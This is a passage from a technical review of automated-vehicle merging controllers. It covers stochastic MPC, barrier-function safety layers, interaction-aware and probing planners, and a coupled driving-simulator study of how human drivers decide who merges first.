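Control engineers usually replan with model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller optimises a plan over a few seconds, applies only its first command, and optimises again at the next step with new measurements. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*, Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues (2020) use a version with a chance constraint, which requires the car's position at each future step to be safe with probability at least $\beta$. They call $\beta$ the risk parameter, although raising it makes the car more cautious.

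A CEI model does most of its computation when it replans, whereas MPC spreads its computation evenly. This is why the 2023 model could not run in real time. The 2024 model took an average of 2.6 seconds to simulate 14.2 seconds of driving, or about 9 milliseconds for each 50-millisecond step. An engineer would still have to measure the slowest step, because that is likely to be when the car needs a new plan.

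A CEI car holds its acceleration and then changes it abruptly. MPC can limit how much the commands change between steps, as Brüdigam and colleagues do, but it also responds to every fluctuation in the forecast. Huang and colleagues start each search from the previous trajectory to keep the car's path stable. This resembles step 2 of the CEI algorithm, but their planner searches every cycle, even when the risk has not changed.

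Holding an acceleration may make the car easier for other drivers to predict, as it would for a driver who forms beliefs as the 2024 model does. People in the Delft simulator also controlled their speed in steps. Neither point shows that drivers would understand an intermittent controller better than a smooth one, and nobody appears to have compared the two directly.

The two schemes should respond about equally fast to an emergency, because a sudden jump in risk triggers a CEI replan at the next step. They differ more when the change is small or favourable. If the other driver begins to yield, MPC can use the extra room immediately, while a CEI car keeps slowing until the waiting time has passed.

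Replanning at every step can also weaken the safety limit, because a planner that allows a 5% risk each time can exceed 5% over the whole mission. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) instead limits the probability of leaving the safe region at any time during the mission. Its controller tracks the remaining probability of staying safe, which the method preserves on average but not in every run.

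Tests with a single such controller also do not show what happens when several meet. Dang (2024), in *Distributed Stochastic Model Predictive Control for a Microscopic Interactive Traffic Model*, noted that this had not been studied and simulated highway traffic in which every vehicle used such a controller.

### When no plan meets the limit

Full braking is the simplest fallback, but it can cause a collision with a car close behind, and it may come too late. The 2025 model compares four emergency plans (full braking and full acceleration in each lane) and, for a single step, follows the one with the lowest perceived risk. It then searches again under the relaxed limit. This gives the optimiser more plans to choose from, but it also accepts more danger when the danger is already greatest.

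It is better to keep an escape available before the search fails. Huang and colleagues' planner builds a tree of trajectories whose branches all share an initial stretch. This stretch must be safe under every predicted behaviour of the other cars and last longer than one replanning cycle, so the car can wait for new information before it commits to a branch. This protects the car only against the predicted behaviours. Huang and colleagues note that in earlier methods of this kind, the tree grows exponentially with the length of the forecast and the number of vehicles.

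Brüdigam and colleagues keep a stored backup instead. At each step, their controller finds an efficient plan under the chance constraint, then checks whether the car could still reach a safe state after the plan's first command, whatever the other cars legally do. The result determines what the car does:

- If the efficient plan passes the check, the car applies its first command and stores the new backup.
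- If there is no efficient plan but a backup exists from the current position, the car starts following that backup.
- If the controller cannot find a new backup, the car continues with the stored one, which ends in a standstill.

They prove that a safe plan then exists at every step. The proof assumes that the car starts with a valid backup plan, that the prediction covers everything the other vehicles can do, and that those vehicles obey the traffic rules and brake no harder than the automated car can. A distracted driver breaks these assumptions. In a merge, the car can approach a gap freely but cannot enter it until it has a worst-case backup plan from inside the gap, so it may still wait on the ramp in dense traffic.

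*Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2022) proves a similar result for more general systems. Its controller applies the efficient command only if the backup problem will remain solvable after any allowed disturbance. This requires a bound on the disturbance. A Gaussian belief does not provide one, so an engineer would have to choose where to cut off its tails.

### A control barrier function for ramp merging

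An engineer can also leave the planner as it is and add a separate layer that corrects its commands. One such layer uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the car is from an unsafe state, and limits how quickly that measure may fall. *Probabilistic Safety-Assured Adaptive Merging Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lyu, Luo and Dolan, 2021) applies this method to an automated car on the main road and a human-driven car joining from a ramp.

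For two cars a distance $d$ apart, with a minimum allowed distance $R$, the function and its rule are

$$h = d^2 - R^2, \qquad \dot h + \alpha h \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive number. If the rule always holds, $h$ never falls below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so the cars never come closer than $R$. In effect, the rule caps the closing speed at $\alpha h/2d$. With $R$ at 8 metres and $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, the cap is 4.2 metres per second when the cars are 20 metres apart, 0.9 at 10 metres and zero at 8. A larger $\alpha$ lets the car approach faster and brake later.

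A higher-level planner proposes an acceleration, and the layer chooses the closest one that satisfies the rule with probability at least $\eta$, set to 99% in the main test. Because the model's motion noise is Gaussian, this requirement becomes a simple limit on acceleration, which tightens in proportion to the noise. The printed formula for the tightening omits a factor of two that appears in the derivation. If the simulations used the printed formula, the nominal 99% was actually about 88%.

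Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that the cars keep the minimum distance with probability at least $\eta$ does not follow for a whole merge. The underlying theorem requires the rule to hold at every moment, but the chance constraint applies to each step separately, so the allowed chance of at least one breach grows over the merge. A breach only means that the cars closed too quickly for one step, so the cars should be much less likely to break the minimum distance than to breach the rule, but the constraint does not determine how much less likely.

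The guarantee also assumes that the automated car knows the other car's speed and the distribution of the other car's motion noise, and that the other driver applies no acceleration. The model can represent a driver who speeds up to close the gap only as random noise.

The layer can fail to find a solution even when the situation is safe. Suppose the cars are 10 m apart and closing at 3 m/s, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and no noise. Braking at 6 m/s² for a tenth of a second cuts the closing speed to 2.4 m/s, which is above the cap of 0.9 m/s. No available acceleration satisfies the rule, even though continuing to brake at the same rate would stop the cars from closing within 0.75 m and there are 2 m to spare.

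When necessary, Lyu and colleagues' algorithm raises $\alpha$ to the smallest value that allows a solution, here about 1.3. That solution is maximum braking if the car is behind or maximum acceleration if it is ahead. In an emergency, the layer therefore does much the same as the 2024 CEI fallback, including the full braking that Lyu and colleagues warn about in other methods.

They acknowledge that no $\alpha$ can help a car that is already going too fast to avoid a collision. But the algorithm may not detect this in time, because a large enough $\alpha$ always satisfies the rule for one more step while the cars are still more than $R$ apart. At a closing speed of 6 metres per second, the car in the example would need 3 metres to brake and have only 2, yet the algorithm would still find a solution. A vehicle therefore needs a separate check of its stopping distance.

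In 400 simulated merges with random starting conditions, the cars always stayed at least 8 metres apart, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.75%. In a separate comparison, a layer with a fixed $\alpha$ had no solution for more than 100 time steps and broke the minimum distance, while the adaptive layer kept it.

### A layer that assumes the worst

In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018) drop the assumption that the other car keeps its speed. They use reachability analysis to compute in advance every relative position and motion from which a driver trying to collide could succeed. On the road, a planner updates the path about three times a second, and a controller follows it at 100 steps a second. Near these states, the controller is restricted to commands that keep an escape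 open, with some slack in the restriction so that a solution always exists.

Tests of this controller used a full-sized car, which had to swap lanes with a virtual car driven by a person, and a one-tenth-scale model car. When the virtual car swerved at it, the automated car moved aside just enough. A simulated controller that switched entirely to avoidance swerved well outside the lane.

The safety guarantee still failed in the strict sense, because the car repeatedly entered the region calculated to be unsafe. The calculation assumed instant steering, but the real wheels took about a second to turn from one side to the other. A larger safety buffer would have pushed the car out of its lane from the start.

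### Diagnosing failures from the logs

When the controller finds no feasible plan, the log contains failed searches at successive steps and commands stuck at full braking or full acceleration. An engineer can look for the cause by replaying the moment offline and trying many plans directly. In the 2024 model, this only requires trying every possible acceleration. If one of them meets the risk limit, the optimiser failed to find it, and more starting points or a smoother risk function may fix the problem. If none does, the controller probably reacted too late or its belief was too wide for the risk limit. An earlier trigger or a better forecast would then help more than relaxing the limit.

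When the controller replans often, the perceived risk follows a sawtooth pattern with short intervals between replans, and the acceleration changes in repeated small steps. Lowering the risk limit for new plans usually helps more than raising the threshold that triggers replanning, because a higher threshold only delays the response. If the risk jumps between readings while the other car drives steadily, the speed estimate needs smoothing. If the risk climbs steadily after each replan, the new plans may still have an expected overlap with the other car.

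If the car keeps crawling after the conflict has passed, the log will show a perceived risk near zero, a constant speed below the desired one and no replans. The engineer should check that a lower threshold exists and that brief spikes in risk are not restarting the waiting time. Smoothing the risk signal or shortening the wait can fix the second problem. If the wait is too short, the log will show the car speeding up and then braking again for the same vehicle.

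## Allowing for the other driver's reactions

A driver in the through lane may brake because the automated car has begun to merge. The controller can wait until it observes the braking, predict it when comparing plans, or choose a movement partly to provoke the braking.

Suppose the automated car plans to merge in four seconds, just ahead of a car in the through lane. If that car holds its speed, the expected gap is zero, and the collision risk is 50% when the controller's belief about the gap has a standard deviation of 2.5 metres. If the driver brakes at 1 m/s² from now, the expected gap is 8 metres and the risk is below 0.1%.

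### Waiting, predicting or probing

A CEI driver would compute a risk of 0.5 for this merge, because the model by Siebinga and colleagues accounts for the other driver's reaction only once it shows in that car's motion. The approach makes no assumption about what the other driver wants. It works best when the other driver reacts early enough to leave time to use the gap. On a short ramp, a car with a strict risk limit could reach the end of the ramp while waiting for a gap that would have opened only in response to its merge.

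Other controllers use a driver model to predict how the other driver would react to each candidate plan. If the model gives a 60% chance that the driver will brake in response to the merge, the estimated risk in the example falls to about 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. To meet a 5% limit, the controller would need to be 90% confident that the driver will brake. In dense traffic, this approach can find merges that a controller using a fixed forecast would reject. But it relies on the driver reacting to the merge by braking, and the true risk is still 0.5 if the driver does not.

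A probing controller would first move slightly towards the lane line. If the other driver brakes, the car merges, and if not, it drops back. This works only if yielding and competing drivers react differently to the movement and the car can still retreat. Probing is most useful when watching the other driver reveals nothing about their plan.

### The driver as a reward maximiser

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that predicts how a human driver will respond to each plan. It models the human as maximising a reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as keeping a preferred speed, staying in the lane and avoiding other cars. The weights are learned by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for values that make a person's recorded driving a likely choice.

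For a starting state $x$ and a candidate plan $u_R$, the predicted human response is

$$u_H^*(x,u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x,u_R,u_H),$$

where $R_H$ is the human's reward. The car then chooses the plan that maximises its own reward, $R_R(x,u_R,u_H^*(x,u_R))$. Because the response depends on the plan, the car can merge ahead of a driver and count on that driver to brake. In the example on Sadigh and colleagues' poster, a planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind instead.

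The optimisation also produced behaviour that nobody had programmed. The car blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and reversed slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. A user study suggested that the car could change people's driving as intended. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) point out in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* that participants in tests of such planners have seen the road from above, as in a video game. They could react, but faced no danger and felt no motion.

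In these equations, the human sees the car's whole plan and responds to it, but never acts to change it. The Delft group criticises this one-way assumption. A real driver might speed up a little to discourage a merge, expecting the car to notice. The model can only represent this as a preference for speed. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), a summary of this line of research, describes extensions in which people also predict the robot's actions, but notes that more complex models of people make real-time planning harder.

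The criticism applies to the driver model more than to the whole system, because a car that keeps replanning does respond to the human. Within a single plan, a CEI driver is no more reciprocal, since its forecast of the other car does not depend on its own plan. However, a reward-based planner may rely on help from the other driver that never comes, which is more dangerous for a vehicle than the mistake a CEI driver may make of not expecting help that would have come.

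### Estimating whether a driver will cooperate

A controller can estimate what kind of driver is in the other car instead of assuming one typical driver. The controller in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* distinguishes two roles in a game. A follower intends to yield and chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome across the other car's possible actions. A leader intends to proceed and chooses the best plan assuming the other driver will act as a follower. The roles describe intentions rather than positions on the road. Even a leader slows down for a car that is about to run out of ramp, because the model predicts that the car will force its way in.

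The controller compares 162 trajectories for the merging car, including some that start a lane change and then abort it. For each trajectory, it predicts how every nearby driver would respond in each of the two roles, and weights the outcomes by its belief about which role the driver has. It rejects a trajectory if the probability of an unsafe outcome exceeds 10%, so if a merge is safe only when a particular driver yields, the controller must be at least 90% confident that the driver will. With several drivers, it adds up their separate probabilities, which gives an upper limit on the joint risk whether or not the drivers act independently.

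Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*, use a richer description from social psychology. Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to other people's rewards relative to their own:

| Type of driver | Weight on own reward | Weight on others' reward |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 |
| Prosocial | 1/2 | 1/2 |
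| Egoistic | 1 | 0 |
| Competitive | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Drivers also differ in how much they care about headway, travel time and effort. The controller keeps a probability for each of 22 combinations and updates them with Bayes' rule as it observes a driver. The controller's forecasts are "not reactive", despite the paper's title. It uses the same forecast of the other driver for every plan it evaluates, because Li and colleagues judged a game-theoretic version too demanding to compute.

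*Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2022) estimates another driver's cooperation while the automated car is changing lanes. At each moment the modelled driver either brakes or tries to reach top speed. A logistic regression predicts the probability of braking from the two cars' relative positions and speeds, and the controller refits it from the last 1.5 seconds of driving. A plan that puts the automated car further ahead can therefore raise the predicted chance of braking. The planner branches on the driver's possible choices and limits the collision probability at each branching to 5%.

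### Which tests included drivers who could react

Several of the best-known success rates come from tests that replayed recordings of real traffic around the automated car. The other cars followed their recorded paths whatever the automated car did.

| Controller | Does the forecast change with the car's plan? | Test | Result | Could the traffic react? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower game | Yes | 198 recorded merges, US Highway 101 | 193 merged (97.5%), 4 failed to merge, 1 collided | No |
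| Leader-follower game | Yes | 8 simulated cases | All merged | Yes |
| Social psychology | No | 75 recorded merges from highD, a German highway dataset | All merged | No |
| Social psychology, later version | No | 200 simulated merges | All merged | Yes |
| Estimated cooperation | Yes | 50 simulated lane changes | 42 finished within 6 seconds, none collided | Yes |

Recorded traffic makes a merge harder in one way, because no driver will brake to avoid the automated car. But a human driver originally merged at each of these places, and the recorded drivers may have made room for that person, leaving a gap that the automated car can use. A test with recorded traffic also cannot show whether the automated car's movements would have made a driver yield, speed up or brake hard. It cannot properly check the intention estimates either, because the recorded drivers were reacting to a different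 car.

The 75 highD merges also come from a single location and less than 40 minutes of one morning. Even if the tests had included other drivers' reactions, 75 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%.

The eight reactive tests of the leader-follower controller are more informative about interaction, but they are few. In four of them, the other drivers played the same game that the controller assumed. In the other four, they used a standard car-following model. In one of these, no driver intended to yield, but the controller wrongly inferred from one driver's long following distance that the driver was yielding. It still merged successfully because the gap was large enough.

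In *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction...*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) repeated the 75 recorded merges with the later social-psychology controller. Because the recorded cars could not respond, as they acknowledge, they added 200 merges in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four levels of willingness to yield. The car merged every time, even when no driver was set to yield. The simulated traffic still followed relatively simple rules, so this is good evidence that the controller can find a gap but weaker evidence that it can negotiate with people.

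This controller rejects a plan only when the computed probability of hitting another car exceeds 50%, so a plan with a 40% chance of collision loses some expected reward but can still be chosen. As in the CEI models, the car relies on replanning, here every half second, to avoid carrying out such a plan to the end.

In the cooperation experiment, the simulated driver braked when it predicted that the automated car would move into its path. Wang, Schuurmans and Patrinos compared seven ways of estimating the driver's choice, with 50 runs each. No run ended in a collision, even when the controller assumed that the driver would always brake. Learning therefore improved efficiency in this experiment but showed no safety benefit. The average driving cost was 157.1 with a good initial estimate alone and 139.5 when the controller also learned online. Without that initial estimate, online learning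 did about as well as counting how often the driver had braked so far (154.3 against 154.9).

### Steering the car to reveal an intention

In one simulation of the later social-psychology controller, the car began to merge behind an altruistic driver, who slowed to let it in. The car then aborted the merge, accelerated and merged ahead of the driver. Li and colleagues describe this as testing the driver's intention, but the controller's objective includes only travel time and collisions, so any information gained about the driver was a by-product.

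A probing controller's objective includes gaining information about the other driver. Sadigh and colleagues rewarded the car for reducing its uncertainty about the driver as well as for progress towards its goal. The resulting behaviour looked like inching forward at an intersection or nudging into a lane to see whether another driver would give way.

Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, add a limit on risk. Their controller repeats these steps ten times a second:

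1. Observe the other car and update the belief. The belief covers intentions (cooperative, neutral or aggressive) and several ways of carrying out each one, called modes. A cooperative driver might slow gently or brake suddenly, for example.
2. Simulate 100 futures for each mode and average the cost of the worst five. This is the conditional value at risk, and it must stay below a set limit.
3. For each mode that is not negligibly unlikely, find the command that best combines probing with influence while respecting the risk limit.
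4. Average these commands, weighted by the probabilities of the modes, and apply the result.

For the first step, suppose the three intentions are equally likely at the start, as are the gentle and sudden modes of the cooperative intention. A new reading has a likelihood of 0.8 under gentle slowing and 0.2 under sudden braking, which average to 0.5 for a cooperative driver. If its likelihood is 0.3 for a neutral driver and 0.2 for an aggressive one, the updated probabilities are 50% for cooperative, 30% for neutral and 20% for aggressive. Given that the driver is cooperative, the probability of gentle slowing rises from 50% to 80%.

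The probing term uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 1.10 for three equally likely intentions, 0.64 for probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and zero when one intention is certain. The controller is meant to favour movements expected to leave the lowest entropy after the next observation. The printed objective has the opposite sign, presumably a misprint, and would favour higher entropy. The formula also gives the modes of unlikely intentions full weight, so a car that is almost sure the driver is cooperative would still gain from learning how an aggressive driver would behave.

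The influence term rewards the car for bringing its own predicted motion close to a target set in advance for each mode. It does not predict how the other driver will change, so any influence depends on the driver's later reaction. Averaging the commands is another weakness, because if the car should accelerate for a cooperative driver and brake for an aggressive one, the average may suit neither. The controller checks each separate command against the risk limit, but not the average that the car carries out.

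Chakravarty and colleagues ran 500 simulations each of a lane merge and an intersection without signals, and compared their method with three earlier planners:

| Planner | Merges completed | Time to merge | Average gap in merges | Crossings completed | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing without a risk limit | 82% | 6.8 s | 9.5 m | 78% | 8.0 s |
| Chance constraints without probing | 87% | 4.7 s | 9.8 m | 84% | 5.8 s |
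| Probing with several predicted futures | 92% | 5.3 s | 8.1 m | 88% | 6.8 s |
| Belief-space steering | 96% | 2.0 s | 7.6 m | 94% | 4.1 s |

The new method was faster and more successful but left the smallest gap in merges. Chakravarty and colleagues call the smaller gap a deliberate trade for efficiency. The method failed in 20 of the 500 merges and 30 of the 500 crossings, and the success rates do not separate crashes from unfinished manoeuvres. Some failures occurred in dense, fast traffic, where the car had little room to probe, misjudged aggressive drivers and committed to unsafe paths.

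Chakravarty and colleagues used simulated drivers that could react, adapted from the 2024 CEI merging model. They made the drivers deterministic, so that the drivers responded predictably to probes. This makes the test favourable to probing, because a real driver may miss a small movement, or slow down just after it for an unrelated reason.

### When a probe becomes pressure

A CEI driver yields only once the perceived risk exceeds a threshold, so a probe works only by creating more risk than the driver will accept. If real drivers behave the same way, testing whether someone will yield is not clearly distinct from pushing them to yield.

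The intersection simulations show how easily an attempt to detect another driver's plan can influence it. Both cars arrived together, and neither had the right of way. The automated car made small forward movements to detect whether the other driver would yield. The driver yielded, partly because they took these movements as a sign that the automated car would go first, and this avoided a deadlock.

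An autonomous car can influence another driver without pressuring them. Sadigh and colleagues' car did this when it reversed at an intersection, yielding to the other driver. In another case it blocked two lanes, which left the other driver only one way forward. Both plans came from the same kind of optimisation, so an engineer who wants to allow yielding but forbid blocking must specify that in the objective or the constraints.

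The engineer sets the risk limit that Chakravarty and colleagues use, and it applies to the cost of the automated car's simulated futures. They present the limit as keeping probes within human risk tolerance, but it does not measure how dangerous the probe seems to the other driver. A CEI model could estimate that perceived danger, which is the evaluation role Siebinga proposed for the model.

A simpler check is whether the other driver can safely ignore the probe. If a through-lane car is closing at 2 metres per second with a 10-metre gap, its driver needs to brake at only 0.2 m/s² to avoid a collision. At a closing speed of 6 metres per second and a gap of 6 metres, the required braking is 3 m/s², and the driver has little choice but to brake. An engineer could limit how hard a probe may force the other driver to brake, and require the automated car to keep a way back into its own lane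 until that driver has responded.

A complete ban on influencing other drivers would go too far. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* notes that human drivers also nudge into a lane to make others slow down, and a car that never did so might be unable to merge in dense traffic. A strict cap on influence is easier to justify on an on-ramp than at an unregulated intersection, because the through-lane driver has the right of way.

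### Testing the driver model on natural traffic

A controller that relies on predicted reactions is limited by the accuracy of its driver model. Siebinga and colleagues argued in 2021 that engineers should test this model against natural traffic before putting the controller in a vehicle. They found no such validation for the two most common driver models in interaction-aware controllers.

Their procedure starts with recordings, such as drone footage, of drivers who did not know they were being observed. The engineer selects all examples of a relevant manoeuvre, such as a lane change. The tactical stage then checks whether the model does what the human did, where the possible outcomes are changing lanes, staying behind, colliding and leaving the road. The operational stage checks how the model carries out the manoeuvres it got right, using measures such as the gap to the car ahead.

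Measuring only the average distance error could miss the most serious failures. A predicted path that hits a car in the next lane may be only a metre or so from the path the human took, so it would score well even though it includes a collision.

For a case study, Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt the driver model from Sadigh and colleagues' planner. They took 5,581 lane changes to the left from highD and fitted a separate set of reward weights to each. The fitting failed for 2,302 of them, apparently in most cases because the weights would have rewarded drivers for departing from their desired speed. They then put each of the 3,279 fitted models in the scene it was fitted to and gave it the exact future paths of the surrounding cars. Every human driver in these scenes had changed lanes safely.

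| What the model did | Share of 3,279 scenes |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, like the human | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

If the failed fits also count as errors, the model reproduced the right manoeuvre in only 24% of the original lane changes.

When the model did change lanes, it left smaller margins than people do. It crossed the line with an average time gap of 0.85 seconds to the car ahead, compared with 1.05 seconds for the humans, and its closing speed relative to the gap was about two and a half times as high. A controller using this model could overestimate how aggressive other drivers are and drive too cautiously. An error in predicting the manoeuvre itself is more dangerous, because the controller might accelerate alongside a car that it wrongly predicts will stay in its lane.

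One cause of the collisions was that the model represents danger as a zone of fixed size around each car. People changing lanes in traffic often enter this zone, and the fitting procedure can account for that only by giving the driver a very low weight on avoiding collisions. In the simulation, a model with such a low weight may stay in its lane and hit the car ahead. Siebinga and colleagues expect other models with distance-based zones to have the same problem, and recommend measures such as time to collision instead.

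The test was harsh in that the model planned only a fifth of a second ahead (five steps at 25 steps a second), which is far too short to capture the benefit of overtaking a slow truck. Siebinga and colleagues kept the number of steps from the original planner, took the step length from the dataset, and did not test a longer horizon. They also did not connect the model to a controller, so the 26.7% is a rate of wrong predictions, not a crash rate for automated cars. A controller that replans often might tolerate some of these errors.

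The case study tested whether the model would change lanes, whereas a merging controller needs to predict whether a through-lane driver will make room. An engineer could apply the same two stages to recorded merges by keeping the merging car on its recorded path and letting the model drive the through-lane car. The engineer would check who goes first at the tactical stage, then how hard the modelled driver brakes and what gap results at the operational stage. Recordings suit this test better than they suit a test of the controller, because the recorded through-lane driver was reacting to that merging car. But they contain only the approaches that human drivers made, so researchers would have to use a simulator or a closed track to learn how people respond to an unfamiliar probe.

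## How the controller resolves a merging conflict

In a CEI model, the order of the two cars results from each driver correcting their own plan in response to what the other car does, rather than from a rule about who goes first. Scenario B of the 2023 simulations shows how this works when neither driver has an obvious claim to go first.

### Scenario B, step by step

In the merge used earlier as an example, the left car travels at 10 metres per second and the right car at 9, and the right car has a head start of 1.2 metres. Both drivers want to hold their speed, and both have the default thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. If neither reacts, the left car reaches the merge point after 5 seconds with the right car's centre 3.8 metres behind its own. The cars are 4.5 metres long, so they would collide. Siebinga and colleagues project an overlap of 1 metre, slightly more than these distances give on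 a straight road, presumably because the cars meet at an angle.

At the start, neither driver perceives a conflict because their plans reach only four seconds ahead. The left driver's plan ends 10 metres before the merge point, and the right driver's ends almost 13 metres before it. As the cars advance, the far ends of the plans enter the area where the cars could touch. The perceived risk rises above 0.5, and each driver looks for a plan with a risk below 0.35.

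Both drivers brake. This is odd for the left driver, who was due to arrive first and could have got clear by speeding up a little. The short plan is a likely reason, because braking pulls the end of the plan back out of the area where the cars could touch. This lowers the computed risk without settling who goes first. If both cars brake equally hard, the left car still gains only 1 metre on the right one for each second of delay.

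After about a second, the left driver switched from braking to accelerating. The model changes strategy only when the current one fails, so by then harder braking could no longer meet the risk limit. Siebinga and colleagues say accelerating worked because the left car was still slightly faster.

The left car's acceleration lowers the right driver's perceived risk, so the right driver does not need to change the existing plan and keeps slowing down. Once the risk is below 0.2 and two seconds have passed since the last replan, the right driver speeds up again towards 9 metres per second. The left car has gone first, and the same rule lets its driver return to 10 metres per second.

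Scenario A is identical except that the cars start level, so the left car would pass 0.2 metres clear of the right one. The left driver accelerates slightly and the right driver does nothing. The left driver's risk rises earlier because that car is due at the merge point earlier, and this driver's correction removes the right driver's reason to act. The 1.2-metre head start therefore turns a small adjustment by one driver into a second of braking by both.

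Scenario B is a single run of a deterministic model. It shows that the mechanism can resolve a conflict, but people might resolve the same conflict differently. The Delft group needed pairs of real drivers to find out.

### The paired-driver experiment

*Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) describes an experiment with nine pairs of volunteers. Each participant saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled only the acceleration of one of them, using the pedals of a games controller. A curtain separated the two participants, and both wore noise-cancelling headphones playing music, so they could communicate only through the movement of the cars.

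The track had three 50-metre sections. The cars first drove through a tunnel at fixed speeds, and the drivers gained control when both cars had left it, on average 4.9 seconds before the merge point. In a pilot version, the tunnel hid the other car, and drivers accelerated as soon as they came out because they anticipated a car they had not yet seen. The researchers made both cars visible in the tunnel to prevent this.

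Drivers were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. The steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from that speed. Neither car had the right of way, and the screen randomly mirrored each driver's view so that habits about traffic from the left or right would cancel out.

Each of the 11 conditions combined a difference in initial speed (zero or 0.8 metres per second) with a projected headway (0, 2 or 4 metres in favour of either driver). Projected headway is the distance between the front bumpers at the merge point if both cars hold their speed. All of these headways are less than a car length, so every trial began on a collision course. Each pair drove each condition ten times, for a total of 990 trials.

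### Who went first

The starting positions and speeds decided who went first in most of the trials. In five conditions the same driver went first in every trial, across all nine pairs, and in a sixth there was one exception. In four more, one driver went first clearly more often than the other. The split was nearly even only when the cars started level and at the same speed.

Siebinga and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to these outcomes. They give its coefficients in the preprint, *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023). Leaving out a small, non-significant bias towards the right-hand driver, the log-odds that a driver goes first are

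$$1.15\,h - 3.41\,\Delta v,$$

where $h$ is the driver's projected headway advantage in metres and $\Delta v$ is how much faster the driver is going, in metres per second. Each metre of projected headway roughly triples the odds. The formula gives these chances for the situations in the experiment:

| The driver's situation | Chance of going first |
|---|---|
| Due to arrive level, same speed | 50% |
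| Due 4 m ahead, 0.8 m/s faster | 87% |
| Due to arrive level, 0.8 m/s slower | 94% |
| Due 4 m ahead, same speed | 99% |
| Due 2 m ahead, 0.8 m/s slower | 99% |
| Due 4 m ahead, 0.8 m/s slower | Over 99% |

Being slower helps a car merge first, apparently because drivers think the car that is ahead has the better claim. If two cars are due at the merge point at the same time, the slower one must be closer to it. With speeds of 9.6 and 10.4 metres per second, the slower car is almost 4 metres ahead when the drivers gain control.

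The formula gives the faster left driver about a 70% chance of going first in Scenario B, which lies just outside the range of speeds tested. The simulated outcome is therefore the more likely one among people, though far from certain.

Siebinga and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of recorded traffic that labelled through-lane drivers "rude" if they overtook a merging car and "courteous" if they let it in. In the simulator, the same people went first or second depending mainly on where they started. A controller whose intention filter ignores starting position could mistake a driver who merely happened to be ahead for an aggressive one.

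The drivers also seemed to agree from the start on who would go first. Many accelerated or braked as soon as they gained control, and in most trials without a collision, one driver's first move was to speed up and the other's was to slow down. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that the drivers shared an idea of the likely outcome. However, both had watched the same scene from above for the length of the tunnel. On a real ramp, one driver often notices the other first and may act before being noticed.

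The researchers measured how hard a conflict was by its conflict resolution time, the time from the tunnel exit until the cars would no longer collide if both held their current speeds. In the preprint's regression, this time averages 0.6 seconds when the cars have equal speeds and the driver with a 4-metre projected advantage goes first. It averages 2.6 seconds, more than half of the time available, when the other driver goes first.

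### Evidence that people hold their acceleration

The drivers' speeds, plotted against time, form straight lines with sharp corners, often making a triangle. Each driver holds a constant acceleration along a line and abruptly chooses a new one at a corner. Siebinga and colleagues call this intermittent piecewise-constant control.

They argue that the observed pattern fits satisficing better than driver models that optimise continuously, because a driver who constantly minimised the squared difference between actual and desired speed would produce curves.

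The researchers based this on the shape of the traces and did not test how well a continuous model could fit them. The simple pedal and five-second task may also have encouraged people to press once and hold. However, the researchers cite earlier studies that found the same kind of control in truck drivers on real roads and in steering in high-fidelity simulators. The pattern is probably real, but it may be less clear on a highway, where drivers have more to control.

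### How closely the model matched the drivers

For the 2024 model, Siebinga and colleagues simulated all 990 trials again, using the risk thresholds they had fitted to the 18 participants.

The model reproduces the triangular speed traces, but this is weak evidence for the model because it can only plan constant accelerations, which always produce straight lines. The timing of the corners is a better test because it depends on when the perceived risk crosses a threshold. In the one pair described in detail, the simulated left driver changed plan at about the same moments as the real one.

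The model also reproduces the main influences on who goes first. A simulated driver is more likely to go first with a projected headway advantage and less likely to at a higher speed. The effect of speed is weaker than in people, most visibly when the cars are due to arrive at the same time and differ only in speed. Siebinga and colleagues suggest that people may systematically underestimate speed differences, or that the driver behind may prefer braking to accelerating, whereas the model penalizes both equally.

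Simulated drivers departed from their initial speed by an average of 0.31 metres per second more than people did. A larger difference in initial speed also had opposite effects on the size of people's corrections and the model's. The researchers do not know what causes the effect in people. They attribute part of the discrepancy to the model's belief, in which position and speed have separate effects, whereas in people the effect of one depended on the other.

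People collided in 28 of the 990 trials and the model in 29. With so few collisions, the underlying rates could still differ by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction, which is about half the collision rate. The human collisions occurred in all 11 conditions, with five in the level, equal-speed condition and one to four in each of the others.

The similar counts show that the model fails about as often as people do in a game-like task, but they don't measure road safety. Siebinga and colleagues think the low stakes may have made the drivers take more risks. But they also note that most participants knew their partner and may have been more courteous than they would be to a stranger.

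### Standstills caused by miscommunication

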